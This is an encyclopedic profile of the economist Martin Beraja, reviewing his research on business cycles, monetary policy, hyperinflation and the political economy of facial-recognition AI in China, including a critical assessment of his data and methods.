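# Martin Beraja: from macroeconomics to the political economy of AI

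## Education and career, from Buenos Aires to Berkeley

Martin Beraja is an Argentine economist who studies business cycles, the swings of an economy between recession and expansion, and the economics of artificial intelligence (AI). He is an associate professor in the Economic Analysis and Policy Group at the University of California, Berkeley's Haas School of Business. He moved there in 2025 after eight years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

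Beraja trained as a macroeconomist, someone who studies the economy as a whole, and his early papers, written before he turned to AI, deal with recessions, monetary policy and inflation. In an earlier version of his web page, he described his subject as government policy, both to steady business cycles and to respond to digital technology. He now describes his recent work as "the macroeconomics of artificial intelligence", in which he includes property rights, the productivity of firms and how workers adjust.

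Sources differ on Beraja's title at Berkeley. An earlier version of his page and Analysis Group's *Martin Beraja*, a profile on the economics consultancy's website, both list him as "Acting Associate Professor". His current page lists him as "Associate Professor", and it is the better guide because he writes it himself and has since dropped "acting". Under the University of California's *Acting Appointments* (2019), the prefix marks a temporary appointment, often for someone the university is considering for a regular professorship. An acting associate professor can hold the title for up to two years at a time and four in total. Moving to a regular post requires the chancellor's approval and a review by the Academic Senate, the faculty's governing body. The two titles are most likely two stages of one appointment.

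### Buenos Aires and Chicago

Beraja earned a BA in economics in 2008 and an MA in economics in 2010 from Universidad Torcuato Di Tella, a private university in Buenos Aires. His March 2024 CV also lists two prizes from 2008, one for the highest grades in economics and one for the best undergraduate thesis (Beraja, 2024).

He went on to the University of Chicago in 2010 and received his PhD in 2016 with a thesis titled "Essays in Macroeconomics". A Marshall Field Fellowship supported him for the first five years, and a dissertation fellowship from the economics department supported him for the sixth.

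Three professors advised him. Fernando Alvarez works on money and inflation, particularly how firms decide when to change their prices. Erik Hurst studies how households spend, work and buy homes, often by comparing regions of one country. Veronica Guerrieri works on credit, labor markets and monetary policy, including a 2026 paper with Luca Fornaro on monetary policy during the green transition (listed in CREI's *Recent Publications*). Beraja later published with Alvarez on prices in Argentina, and with Hurst on regional business cycles and mortgage refinancing.

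Cause and effect in macroeconomics are "hard to identify when many forces are at play simultaneously", as Beraja (2023) wrote in *Research Statement*. Anyone who trains in the field faces this problem, which laboratory scientists mostly avoid. If a central bank cuts interest rates whenever a recession looms, low rates and high unemployment will appear together in the data, even if every cut created jobs. Economists call the way a study separates cause from mere correlation "identification". Much of Beraja's work with Hurst does this by comparing regions within the United States, where the same national event can have different effects in different places.

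Even with good identification, a study may establish what one tax cut did in one state but not what a larger or nationwide cut would have done. That is a counterfactual question, about what would have happened under a different policy or event. Economists usually answer it with a structural model, a set of equations for how households, firms and governments behave. The answer is only as reliable as the equations, and two models that fit the past equally well can give different predictions for a policy that nobody has tried.

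Beraja worked on such questions from the start. MIT Economics' *Martin Beraja awarded NSF CAREER Award* (2023) describes a project that uses a method from his job market paper, the paper a new PhD sends to hiring departments. The project measures how much fiscal integration, the federal taxes and transfers that American states share, stabilizes regional business cycles. Data alone cannot answer this question because nobody can observe the same states without a federal budget.

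Judging by his schedule, he did well on the job market. In 2016 he gave talks at thirteen places, including Harvard, Yale, Stanford, Princeton and MIT. The *Review of Economic Studies*, a leading economics journal, also chose him for its annual tour, on which a handful of new PhDs present their work at European universities.

### Princeton and MIT

After his doctorate, Beraja spent a year at Princeton as a postdoctoral research associate in the economics department and the Louis A. Simpson Center for the Study of Macroeconomics. MIT hired him as an assistant professor in 2017. A year later it gave him the Pentti J. K. Kouri career development chair, a fixed-term named post of the kind American universities use to support younger faculty. He kept the chair when MIT promoted him to associate professor in 2023.

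According to an October 2024 update of his CV (Beraja, 2024), Beraja taught Principles of Macroeconomics to undergraduates and Advanced Macroeconomics to doctoral students at MIT from 2017 to 2024. For one year he also taught a course on research and communication in economics. In 2018 he joined the doctoral admissions committee. By October 2024, three students had finished theses under his supervision, and six more were working on theirs.

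The same CV shows roughly when he turned to AI. In 2019 he published three papers, all on macroeconomics, two of them in a single issue of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. His first listed talk at an AI conference was in Toronto in 2020. By the end of 2023 he had published two papers on AI in China with the economists David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. He also kept working on macroeconomics, and his list of unfinished work includes papers on durable goods and the strength of economic recoveries as well as on AI.

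In 2023, Beraja received a CAREER Award for work on both subjects from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds basic research. He describes it as the foundation's most prestigious award for early-career faculty. According to MIT Economics, the money supports five projects, two of which concern business cycles. One is the study of fiscal integration, and the other is about how spending on durable goods, such as cars and furniture, should affect the design of stimulus checks.

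The remaining three projects are about governments and technology. One covers the international effects of China's lead in surveillance technology. Another is about how to regulate industries that a few firms may come to dominate, such as digital ones where a company with more data has a growing advantage over its rivals. The fifth project is about workers who have to change jobs. Beraja had already studied the best policy response when automation displaces people, and here he extends that work to other causes, such as freer trade or a carbon tax. In the same year he won a grant from MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing under the heading "AI for Augmentation and Productivity".

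### The National Bureau of Economic Research

Outside his universities, Beraja's main affiliation is with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private, nonprofit network of more than 1,900 academic economists. It was founded in 1920 and is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its affiliates keep their university posts and meet several times a year in 19 research programs. One of its committees determines when recessions in the United States begin and end.

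Economists know the NBER best for its working papers, which researchers circulate before a journal has accepted them. The NBER puts out roughly 1,200 a year, without peer review, so that other researchers can discuss and criticize the findings. Journal publication can be slow. A paper by Beraja and Christian Wolf on economic recoveries, for example, which Beraja dates to 2022, was still under revision for the *Review of Economic Studies* in October 2024. NBER authors must disclose financial or other interests that might bear on their work, and they may not make policy recommendations.

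Beraja is a faculty research fellow at the NBER, its rank for scholars without tenure. Tenured professors can become research associates, who make up about four fifths of the network. In 2018, economists nominated 214 candidates for fellowships and 45 received one, according to the NBER Reporter's *New Research Associates and Faculty Research Fellows for 2018* (2018).

His CVs list three NBER programs. He joined Economic Fluctuations and Growth, the program closest to his training, in 2017, the year he arrived at MIT, and Productivity, Innovation and Entrepreneurship in 2024, when AI had become a large part of his work. The March and October 2024 versions of his CV both give 2010 as the year for Monetary Economics.

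That date is almost certainly a mistake. In 2010 Beraja was finishing a master's degree in Buenos Aires and starting a doctorate in Chicago. The NBER accepts only nominees whose primary academic post is at a North American college or university, and a new doctoral student has no such post. NBER name tags from 2014 also suggest that he was not yet an affiliate. Affiliates' tags have "and NBER" after the university's name, as on the tag of Chang-Tai Hsieh, a Chicago colleague of Alvarez and Hurst, but Beraja's has only "University of Chicago".

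Beraja lists his posts from newest to oldest, and the fellowship in Monetary Economics appears between posts that began in 2023 and 2018, which suggests that it began between those years. One guess is 2020, which differs from the printed year by a single digit.

Beraja still appears to be an NBER fellow. He was not among the 49 fellows whom the NBER's board promoted to research associate in September 2025 (NBER 2025), nor was he one of the two promoted in the 2026 round of appointments. His NBER rank is a poor guide to his standing at Berkeley, because the NBER decides on promotions on its own schedule.

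### Editing, lecturing and consulting

Beraja has been an associate editor of the *Journal of the European Economic Association* since 2023. He has also refereed for most of the leading economics journals.

Beraja has also taught other economists about AI. In March 2023 he organized the NBER's *Digitization Tutorial* (2023), a two-day course near San Francisco, with Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto and Catherine Tucker of MIT. The speakers included Erik Brynjolfsson and Charles Jones of Stanford and Pascual Restrepo, then at Boston University, and their subjects ranged from digital economics to AI and growth. Beraja gave a 90-minute lecture titled "Artificial Intelligence and Governments: the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly".

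In his March 2024 CV, Beraja listed himself as co-organizer and lecturer from "2023 - present", but the role seems to have ended by then. Goldfarb and Tucker alone organized the NBER's *Digital Economics and AI Tutorial, Fall 2023*, held in Toronto that September, and they worked with Chiara Farronato of Harvard Business School on the Spring 2025 tutorial. In his October 2024 CV, Beraja moved the entry to a list of past lectures and dated it 2022 to 2023.

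In January 2024 the same four economists, Beraja, Farronato, Goldfarb and Tucker, also taught a course called *Digital Economics and the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* for the American Economic Association, the main professional body of economists in the United States. The timetable lists Beraja on the last morning, with an hour on political economy and AI (how AI and political power affect each other) and half an hour on macroeconomics and AI. A few months earlier, in 2023, he gave a keynote at a conference on AI and the economy organized by two German institutes, IZA and Kiel.

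Beraja is also available as a consultant through Analysis Group, which lists him among its affiliated experts, outside academics the firm can bring in to work for its clients. His profile lists expertise in automation, AI surveillance, industry concentration and data as an input to innovation. It also mentions his research on innovation where property rights are in dispute, such as the use of data to train generative AI. Companies and copyright holders have fought over that use in court, so a reader of his papers on the subject has reason to check the disclosure statements. The profile names no client or case, and the listing is not evidence that he has taken one on.

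## Research on recessions, monetary policy and inflation

The United States has had only a few national recessions in living memory, but its states and cities offer many more cases to study. In the Great Recession, the severe downturn that began in late 2007, house prices crashed in California while Texas suffered much less. Beraja describes these regional episodes as smaller, repeated versions of the national business cycle that give researchers more observations and make identification easier. However, comparing two states shows only the effects of factors that differ between them.

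An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Two states have equally large workforces. A housing crash makes households spend less, which cuts employment by 6 percent in State A and 2 percent in State B. Wages fall by half a percent for each percent of jobs lost this way. At the same time, people leave the workforce in both states, which cuts employment by another 4 percent in each state and raises wages there by 2 percent, because employers have fewer workers to choose from.

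| Percent change (invented) | State A | State B | Gap between states | National average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employment, from weak spending | −6 | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| Employment, from people leaving | −4 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| **Employment, total** | −10 | −6 | −4 | −8 |
| Wages, from weak spending | −3 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Wages, from people leaving | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| **Wages, total** | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |

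An economist who compares the states finds that wages fall by 2 points where employment falls by 4, and concludes that wages adjust easily. Another, who looks only at the national figures, finds that 8 percent of jobs are lost while wages do not change, and concludes that wages are rigid. Both have correct data, but the state comparison does not capture the departure of workers, which caused half the national job loss and affected both states equally.

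Even the same shock can affect a single state and the whole country differently. If spending collapses nationwide, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cuts interest rates, but it does not do so for a collapse in Nevada alone. A single state can also borrow from other states and sell to them, which reduces the effect of the shock.

### Wages in the Great Recession

Beraja, Hurst and Ospina (2019), in *The Aggregate Implications of Regional Business Cycles*, tried to use both kinds of evidence together. They wanted to explain why the share of Americans with jobs fell by 7.7 percent between 2007 and 2010 while average hourly pay in dollars rose by about 1 percent. Many economists inferred that employers could not or would not cut wages. This matters for explaining the recession because a fall in spending reduces employment for longer when wages cannot adjust.

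They measured state wages using data on men aged 25 to 54 from large Census Bureau surveys, holding the mix of ages and education constant. They adjusted pay for local prices using scanner data from about 40,000 stores. They originally found that each 1 percent fall in a state's employment went with a 0.72 percent fall in dollar wages. The national figure was roughly 0.5 percent, with pay measured relative to its earlier trend.

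Man Chon Iao, a doctoral student at New York University, later found a mistake in the code. Beraja, Hurst and Ospina (2025) corrected it in *Erratum*, which *Econometrica* published that September. As Beraja and colleagues explained in a January 2025 draft, they had divided each group's total wages by the number of people in it instead of the number with jobs. Suppose 80 people out of 100 work for $20 an hour. The faulty method gives an average wage of $16. If eight of them lose their jobs, that average drops to $14.40, although everyone still working earns $20. The error made wages seem to follow employment more closely than they did.

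The draft has two sets of corrected figures. The first only fixes the error. The second also pools neighboring years (2006 with 2007, and 2010 with 2011) to reduce noise in the survey data.

| Fall in wages per 1 percent fall in employment | Original | Error fixed | Fixed, years pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dollar wages, across states | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Dollar wages, national | 0.51–0.54 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.80–0.85 |
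| Price-adjusted wages, across states | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Price-adjusted wages, national | 0.34–0.37 | 0.31–0.35 | 0.19–0.25 |

The original contrast has reversed in dollar terms. After adjusting for prices, it disappears in the first correction and returns in the second. The correction has weakened the paper's motivation more than Beraja and colleagues acknowledge. They call this part of the paper "purely illustrative" and maintain that no main result depended on it, but in 2019 they called the difference between regional and national cycles "the cornerstone observation on which this paper is built".

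Their main result concerns how rigid wages are, and a weaker version of it still holds. They built a structural model of states that share a currency and a central bank. One of its equations, the wage Phillips curve, links wage growth to conditions in the labor market. If the states are similar enough in structure, the same equation holds for each state and for the country. They could therefore estimate wage rigidity from state data, put that estimate into the national model, and use national data for everything else. They repeated the two steps until the results agreed.

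National data alone implied that 50 percent of wages stay fixed over a year. Adding state data originally lowered the estimate to 24 percent. Fixing the error raised it to 37 percent, and the underlying estimate was no longer statistically significant at the usual level. Beraja and his coauthors then added data for 2012, which lowered the figure to 29 percent and restored significance. They concede that they should have tested other periods in the original paper and report that the estimate varies with the period chosen. A different assumption about how readily people work more for higher pay raises the 37 percent figure to 46 percent, close to the national one. The state data still suggest that wages are more flexible than the national data imply, but the evidence is much weaker than it seemed in 2019.

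National data cannot show how flexible wages are, because the model fits them about equally well with rigid or flexible wages. The explanation of the recession, however, depends on which is assumed. With the more flexible wages, weak spending accounts for much of the job loss up to 2009, but employment should then have recovered much faster than it did. By 2012 the model attributes the slow recovery mainly to labor supply shocks, which lower employment while pushing wages up. Estimated on national data alone, the model attributes far more of the slow recovery to weak spending. The corrected calculations leave this comparison almost unchanged.

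"Labor supply shock" is a label for a pattern whose cause the model does not identify. Beraja and colleagues suggest that former factory workers may have lacked the skills for the jobs on offer. They also mention longer unemployment benefits as a possible cause, but other economists disagree about whether these had much effect.

### Why cheap mortgages missed the hardest-hit cities

Monetary policy raises the same problem of moving from regions to the nation. In November 2008 the Federal Reserve announced its first large bond purchases, now called QE1, and mortgage rates dropped. Most American mortgages have a fixed rate, so homeowners benefit from a drop by refinancing, or replacing the old loan with a cheaper one. Many also borrow more than they owed and spend the extra cash. But lenders generally require borrowers to have some equity, the part of a home's value that exceeds the debt on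 it.

Beraja, Fuster and colleagues (2018), in *Regional Heterogeneity and the Refinancing Channel of Monetary Policy*, examined who could take advantage of the lower rates. They compared 381 metropolitan areas, using mortgage records matched to borrowers' credit files that covered about two thirds of the market. Just before QE1, the typical borrower in Seattle or Philadelphia had equity worth 25 to 30 percent of the home's value. In Las Vegas, 70 percent of borrowers were "underwater", meaning they owed more than their homes were worth, and the typical borrower owed 17 percent more.

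The authors ranked the areas by equity and compared the top and bottom quarters before and after the announcement. The two groups had followed similar trends until then. Over 2009, owners in the bottom quarter refinanced about 7 percent of their mortgage debt. The share was about 5 percentage points higher in the top quarter, even after subtracting the earlier difference between the groups. Owners there also took out about $8 billion more in cash than earlier patterns would predict, or roughly $280 per household. By the spring, new car sales had risen 31 percent from their November level in the top quarter and 15 percent in the bottom one. Unemployment had risen most in the low-equity areas, so the stimulus went mostly to places that needed it less.

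Low-equity cities also had other problems, such as lower credit scores. Controlling for these and many other local differences cuts the estimated effect of equity by more than two thirds, though it remains statistically significant. Beraja and his coauthors reply that falling equity caused some of these differences, since underwater owners default more often. They also followed individual borrowers, who became more likely to take out a car loan just after refinancing, especially if they had withdrawn cash. That pattern fits their account but does not prove it, because some people may have refinanced when they were already planning to buy a car.

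These comparisons do not measure the national effect of QE1. The average refinanced loan saved its borrower at least $160 a month, but lenders received that much less. Their losses are not concentrated in the cities where people refinance, so comparing cities misses them. To include these losses, the authors built a structural model with both borrowers and lenders.

In the model, cutting mortgage rates from 6 to 5 percent raises national consumption by 0.41 percent under 2008 conditions. Under 2001 conditions, when house prices were still rising on average and bore little relation to local unemployment, the same cut raises it by 0.92 percent. The 2008 figure falls to 0.25 percent if all the lenders are American and rises to 0.57 percent if they are all foreign, because then none of the lenders' lost income reduces American spending.

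Two countries with the same average home equity can respond differently to the same rate cut, because the response also depends on how that equity is distributed among owners. Underwater owners cannot refinance, whether they are slightly or deeply underwater, while owners with plenty of equity can both refinance and withdraw cash. In the model, forgiving part of underwater owners' debt or letting them refinance without equity makes rate cuts more powerful. The US government announced a program to allow such refinancing in March 2009, but it had little effect on the number of refinanced loans until 2012.

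Two further papers concern cars and other durable goods. With Christian Wolf, Beraja argues that recoveries are weaker after recessions in which people cut back on services, because a household that delays buying a car often buys it later, while few people make up for missed haircuts. With Nathan Zorzi, his coauthor on automation, he finds that households spend a slightly smaller share of each extra dollar as stimulus checks get larger. Both still appear to be working papers. *Details about Martin Beraja*, an EconPapers bibliographic page updated in April 2026, lists them only in that form, but it may be out of date, since it includes none of the several journal articles he has published after 2019.

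### What hyperinflation does to prices

*From Hyperinflation to Stable Prices*, a 2019 paper by Alvarez, Beraja and colleagues, uses 8.6 million prices that Argentina's statistical agency collected in Buenos Aires between December 1988 and September 1997. The prices cover 506 goods and services, which made up about 84 percent of household spending. Argentina's inflation was almost 5,000 percent in 1989 and about 1,500 percent in 1990. It fell quickly after a stabilization plan in 1991, and prices were nearly stable after 1992. Few countries have gone through such different conditions within a decade.

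"From Hyperinflation to Stable Prices" tests a theory of how firms set prices. In this theory, changing a price has a fixed cost, called a menu cost after the expense of printing new menus. A firm therefore leaves its price alone until the price is far enough from the ideal one to justify the cost.

A simplified calculation shows what the theory predicts when inflation is high. Let *π* be the inflation rate, *T* the time between price changes and *c* the menu cost. Between changes, the firm's price slips by *πT* relative to other prices. If the loss from a wrong price grows with the square of the error, at a rate *B*, the firm's average cost per unit of time is

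*c/T* + *Bπ²T²*/12.

The first term falls and the second rises as the firm waits longer. The total is smallest when *T*³ = 6*c*/(*Bπ²*). The frequency of price changes, 1/*T*, is then proportional to inflation to the power of two thirds, and the size of each change, *πT*, is proportional to inflation to the power of one third. If inflation rises eightfold, firms change prices four times as often, and each change is twice as large.

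The prediction is different near zero inflation, where firms change prices mostly for reasons of their own, such as a more expensive ingredient, and make about as many cuts as increases. A little inflation replaces some of the cuts with increases but hardly affects the total number of price changes.

The Argentine data fit both predictions well. At zero inflation a price lasted about four and a half months, and an increase in annual inflation from 0 to 1 percent barely changed that. In mid-1989 a price lasted about a week. At high rates, doubling inflation raised the frequency of price changes by roughly 40 to 60 percent, and the theory predicts 59 percent.

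The agency visited stores every two weeks or every month, so it missed some changes when prices moved weekly, but leaving out the periods with inflation above 200 percent gives similar results. The theory assumes that inflation stays constant, while Argentines may have expected theirs to end. Beraja separately simulated a disinflation that firms see coming and found that the predictions still roughly held.

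Inflation causes waste in this theory partly because stores change their prices at different times. Two stores may charge different prices for the same good only because one updated its price more recently, and buyers then respond to differences that have nothing to do with costs. Alvarez and colleagues estimate that the loss is negligible below 10 percent inflation, about 1.5 percent of GDP (the economy's annual output) at 100 percent inflation, and 8.5 percent at 500 percent inflation.

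These figures leave out other harms, including the menu costs themselves and the losses of workers whose pay lags behind prices, so the paper does not establish that moderate inflation is harmless. Beraja wrote that his own experience in Argentina had convinced him inflation was costly, and in 2023 he was working on its effect on wages.

### Predicting the effects of a new policy

Each of these three papers relies on a particular structural model. In "A Semi-structural Methodology for Policy Counterfactuals" (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2023), Beraja looked for cases in which an economist can predict the effects of a new policy rule without choosing among rival models. The first chapter of Beraja's Chicago thesis contains an earlier version of the method.

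Using patterns in past data to predict the effects of a new policy runs into the Lucas critique, named after the Chicago economist Robert Lucas. People adapt their behavior to the policy they expect, so a pattern that held under one policy may not hold under another. For example, if households save little because they count on federal help in a recession, their past saving is a poor guide to how much they would save without it.

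Beraja's answer uses a principle he calls counterfactual equivalence. Many models that produce the same data under the current policy rule also predict the same outcome under a different rule. An economist who knows that a group of models has this property can predict the effect of changing the rule without knowing which model is true.

Another invented example, which ignores expectations, shows why this can happen. A state's income falls by $10 billion in a recession. Federal transfers replace a quarter of the loss, or $2.5 billion, and each dollar of transfers raises local income by 80 cents. The transfers therefore raise income by $2 billion, and without them the loss would have been $12 billion. In one model, the 80 cents comes entirely from recipients' own spending. In another, recipients spend 50 cents and local businesses pass on another 30. The two models describe the economy differently,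 but both match the actual loss of $10 billion and predict a loss of $12 billion without transfers.

The economist must still commit to part of a model, which is why the method is only "semi-structural". It also requires linearity, meaning that doubling a shock roughly doubles its effects. Economists often accept this assumption for ordinary business cycles, in which the economy stays fairly close to its normal path. The assumption fits poorly with the mortgage market of 2008, where the response to a rate cut depended on whether owners had enough equity to refinance.

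Beraja applied the method to fiscal integration among the American states and found that employment would differ meaningfully more from state to state without that integration.

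## AI, data and surveillance in China

Beraja's research on China began with the question of whether data a government collects can help private companies innovate. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, an August 2020 working paper, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman studied Chinese companies that make facial-recognition AI, which identifies people from images of their faces.

His coauthors had already worked on political questions. David Yang of Harvard and Noam Yuchtman, then at the London School of Economics, had written together on school curricula and ideology and on why people keep taking part in protests. Yang had also studied media censorship. Beraja was the macroeconomist of the three, and an early draft was closer to his field than the published article. *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, March 2021) used a model of how demand steers innovation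 to weigh economic growth against distorted research and lost civil liberties. The published version has only a short model of a single firm.

Andrew Kao worked on the first paper as a research assistant and became a coauthor of the next two. By 2023 he was a doctoral candidate at Harvard.

In a 2022 talk, Beraja organized the research around two questions: which innovation policies suit technologies that use data, and whether governments could misuse AI for repression. Facial recognition raises both questions because it is a dual-use technology, with government uses such as tracking protesters and commercial uses such as tracking shoppers.

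### Police data and commercial software

A company that works for the police may gain access to street video that no private firm could collect. It can train an algorithm on that video and then adapt the algorithm for shops or offices. But engineers busy with police work have less time for other customers, so a police contract could raise or lower a company's commercial output.

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and searched almost 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found that 1,095 of the companies had won at least one contract. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyze at least 30 million facial images.

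The authors measured innovation by counting the new software and major upgrades that companies must register with the government. They labeled 13,000 products by hand and trained a neural network to sort the rest by intended customer. The network typically chose the right customer 72 percent of the time.

Any government contract brings money, reputation and connections as well as data. To separate out the effect of data, the authors compared companies whose first contracts all came from the police but probably gave them different amounts of video. They called a contract data-rich if it came from a prefecture (an area below the province) with more surveillance cameras per resident than the median, and data-scarce otherwise.

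Three years after a data-scarce contract, a company had released about 5.8 more commercial products than before. After a data-rich contract the increase was about 7.7, a difference of 1.9 products, or 20 percent of earlier commercial output. Even if data explain this whole difference, they account for only about a quarter of the increase after a data-rich contract. The increase in software for government customers was also larger after data-rich contracts, by 2.9 products, so police work did not crowd out commercial work.

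The economist Matilde Bombardini, who discussed a draft in November 2021, was puzzled by the use of cameras per resident to measure data. Bombardini (2021), in *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, gave a hypothetical example with 100,000 cameras in Harbin, a city of 10.6 million people, and 50,000 in Daqing, which has 2.9 million. The measure would rate Daqing as richer in data even though Harbin would have twice as many cameras. Beraja and colleagues replied in the published paper that algorithms learn best from repeated images of the same faces, which require a dense network of cameras. They also repeated the analysis with total cameras and found much the same effect.

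Bombardini also suggested that prefectures with many cameras might choose companies with better growth prospects. Companies with data-rich contracts were indeed older, had more capital and had already released more software. Beraja and his coauthors respond that the two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts, and that controlling for age, capital, funding and past output hardly changes the estimate. These checks make Bombardini's explanation less likely, but they cannot rule out that prefectures chose companies for promise that did not yet show in their records.

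Another of their defenses is weaker. They compared police contracts with contracts from bodies such as public banks and schools, and again found that companies produced more commercial software after winning the contracts likely to provide more data. They argue that this is evidence against selection because better-funded companies win police contracts, while the data-rich police contracts go to worse-funded companies. A footnote puts the companies' average capital at $13 million for data-rich contracts and $61 million for data-scarce ones, but the paper's main table puts it at $35 million and $20 million. If the table is right, better-funded companies were more likely to be in the data-rich group in both comparisons, and selection could have biased both results in the same direction.

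The authors also never observe a company receiving or reusing police video. They infer access from the number of cameras, and Bombardini asked whether the government restricts what companies do with the data. Some indirect evidence suggests that the data reach them. The founder of a leading Chinese AI company said in 2019 that the government was its biggest source of data. Companies with data-rich contracts also later released more software for storing and managing data, as one would expect if they had more of it to handle.

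### The AI-tocracy cycle

The first paper left open whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government stay in power, a question Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined in *AI-tocracy*. The title is their name for a cycle in which AI strengthens an autocracy and the autocracy's purchases stimulate AI innovation. They combined the contract and software records with data on 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. The event data came from GDELT, which extracts events from news reports around the world.

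Police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 incidents a quarter, police purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. If purchases are counted as contracts, that is about 0.7 more, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

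A third factor might cause both the unrest and the purchases. A building boom, for example, could provoke land disputes and also increase the police budget. To address this, the authors used weather as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the amount of unrest but has no other connection to what the police buy. Weather affects whether people gather on a day when protests are breaking out elsewhere in China. A statistical procedure chose the best predictors from 18 weather measures and their combinations, which gave the authors less room to pick the measures that produced the result they wanted.

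The method fails if the weather affects police purchases in some other way. A storm might damage the local economy, or lead a city to buy cameras to watch for floods. Controlling for local income and government revenue does not change the result. Weather does not predict purchases when there is no unrest elsewhere, which counts against the flood explanation.

The size of the weather-based estimate is less certain. The procedure splits the data at random, so the estimate depends on the seed, the number used to start the randomization. The published estimate is 0.38 standard deviations, but the median across 100 seeds is 0.24, much closer to the 0.2 from the simple comparison. The weather evidence therefore supports a causal effect but gives little reason to think the effect is larger than the simple comparison suggests.

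#### Does surveillance reduce unrest?

Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that usually leads to unrest has less effect where the police already have more AI. They used weather because police buy AI where there has been trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of unrest. They found that one standard deviation more AI reduces the effect of such weather by about a quarter. For AI and cameras together, the reduction is more than half.

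Beraja told MIT's news office that the result "suggests that the technology is effective in chilling unrest" (Dizikes 2023, *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*). The estimates support a narrower claim, that AI dampens surges of unrest. In average weather, prefectures with more police AI had almost the same amount of unrest as others. Those with more AI and cameras together had more unrest in average weather, perhaps because the police had invested most where they expected trouble. The estimate for AI alone is also not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in two of its four versions.

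The amount of AI that police own is not random, even if the weather is. A well-run local government, for example, might both buy new technology and prevent unrest by other means. To test for this, the authors looked at AI bought by bodies other than the police and found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. This supports the authors' explanation, but both estimates are imprecise, and a rough calculation from the margins of error suggests that the difference between them could be due to chance. Two further checks, on past unrest and on police hiring, are also consistent with the explanation.

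Censorship could distort the results as well. If police forces with more AI also kept protests out of the news, the technology would seem to work better than it does. The authors reply that censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that the results are similar for protests and for less sensitive events.

Other writers doubt that AI gives autocrats reliable control. Machine learning can reinforce its own biases, and Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) argues that this problem is worse in autocracies, where fewer people can openly criticize the mistakes. The post cites research by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, that makes a similar argument. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, adds that frightened people hide what they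 think, so a system trained on their behavior learns from misleading data.

These objections apply most strongly to software that predicts loyalty or dissent. Recognizing a face is easier because there is a correct answer to check against, although a false match can still lead to an innocent person's arrest. The objections also show that a count of protests can miss opposition, because surveillance might keep people off the streets while making them angrier. The government would then know less about how much opposition it faces.

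#### Do police contracts lead to more innovation?

The authors next looked at companies whose first government contract came from police in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. They call these contracts politically motivated, although they acknowledge they cannot observe the motive. Over the next two years, the companies released about 10 more products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About half of the extra products were commercial.

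A company might need good connections to win any government contract during unrest, and those connections could help it in other ways. The authors therefore also compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in prefectures with similar unrest.

| Extra products two years after a police contract | All software | Commercial software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compared with no contract | 10.7 | 5.1 |
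| Compared with a non-police contract | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| Same, controlling for company size and contract value | 4.0 (not significant) | 2.0 (not significant) |
| Same controls, with unrest predicted from the weather | 4.1 | 1.6 |

The controls cut the estimate by more than half. Beraja and colleagues argue that controlling for contract value overcorrects, because money is one of the ways a contract helps a company innovate. That is a fair reason to keep the larger figure as an estimate of the whole contract's effect. But it also means that much of the gain may come from the money rather than from anything specific to police work, such as access to surveillance data.

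Police contracts that did not follow unrest also led companies to produce more commercial software, but if anything the increase was smaller. Repression therefore seems to help AI companies mainly by giving the police a reason to buy more. Companies with politically motivated contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. This estimate depends on few cases, because only about 1 percent of such companies exported.

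Companies without contracts did not release less software when others won them, which suggests that the industry as a whole gained. But the study covers only facial recognition. If the contracts drew engineers away from medical AI, for example, the data would not show the losses.

#### Do the parts form a cycle?

Evidence for each part of the cycle does not show that the cycle sustains itself. That would require the new software to make the police more effective than the old software did, which the authors do not test. The cycle could also weaken itself, because if facial recognition reduces unrest in a city, the police have one less reason to buy more of it. Police purchases grew steadily over the period, but the paper does not estimate how much of that growth came from unrest.

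Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry owes its success mainly to repression. They also note that other features of autocracy, such as the risk that the state will seize a successful company, may discourage innovation enough to offset the cycle's effect.

Avi Goldfarb, who had organized a course with Beraja that spring, described the paper to Dizikes as "excellent and important" and as pioneering work on AI and political economy.

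### Selling surveillance abroad

If the Chinese state's demand made Chinese companies better at surveillance, other governments might want to buy from them. *Exporting Autocracy via Trade in AI*, a March 2022 outline by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, sets out this hypothesis. The later title, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, is a narrower claim that fits the evidence better.

In the April 2025 version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected data from company announcements and news reports on 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021.

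China has an unusual advantage in surveillance AI. Among the 100 largest economies, China sold the technology to 83 countries and the United States sold it to 57. Compared with other exporters, China's chance of selling to a given country was 47 percentage points higher for surveillance AI than for other advanced technologies.

Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than mature democracies to import surveillance AI, relative to their imports of other advanced technologies, and they are especially likely to buy it from China. China's exports of surveillance AI are skewed toward these governments by about 22 percentage points, again relative to other advanced technologies, while American exports have almost no such bias.

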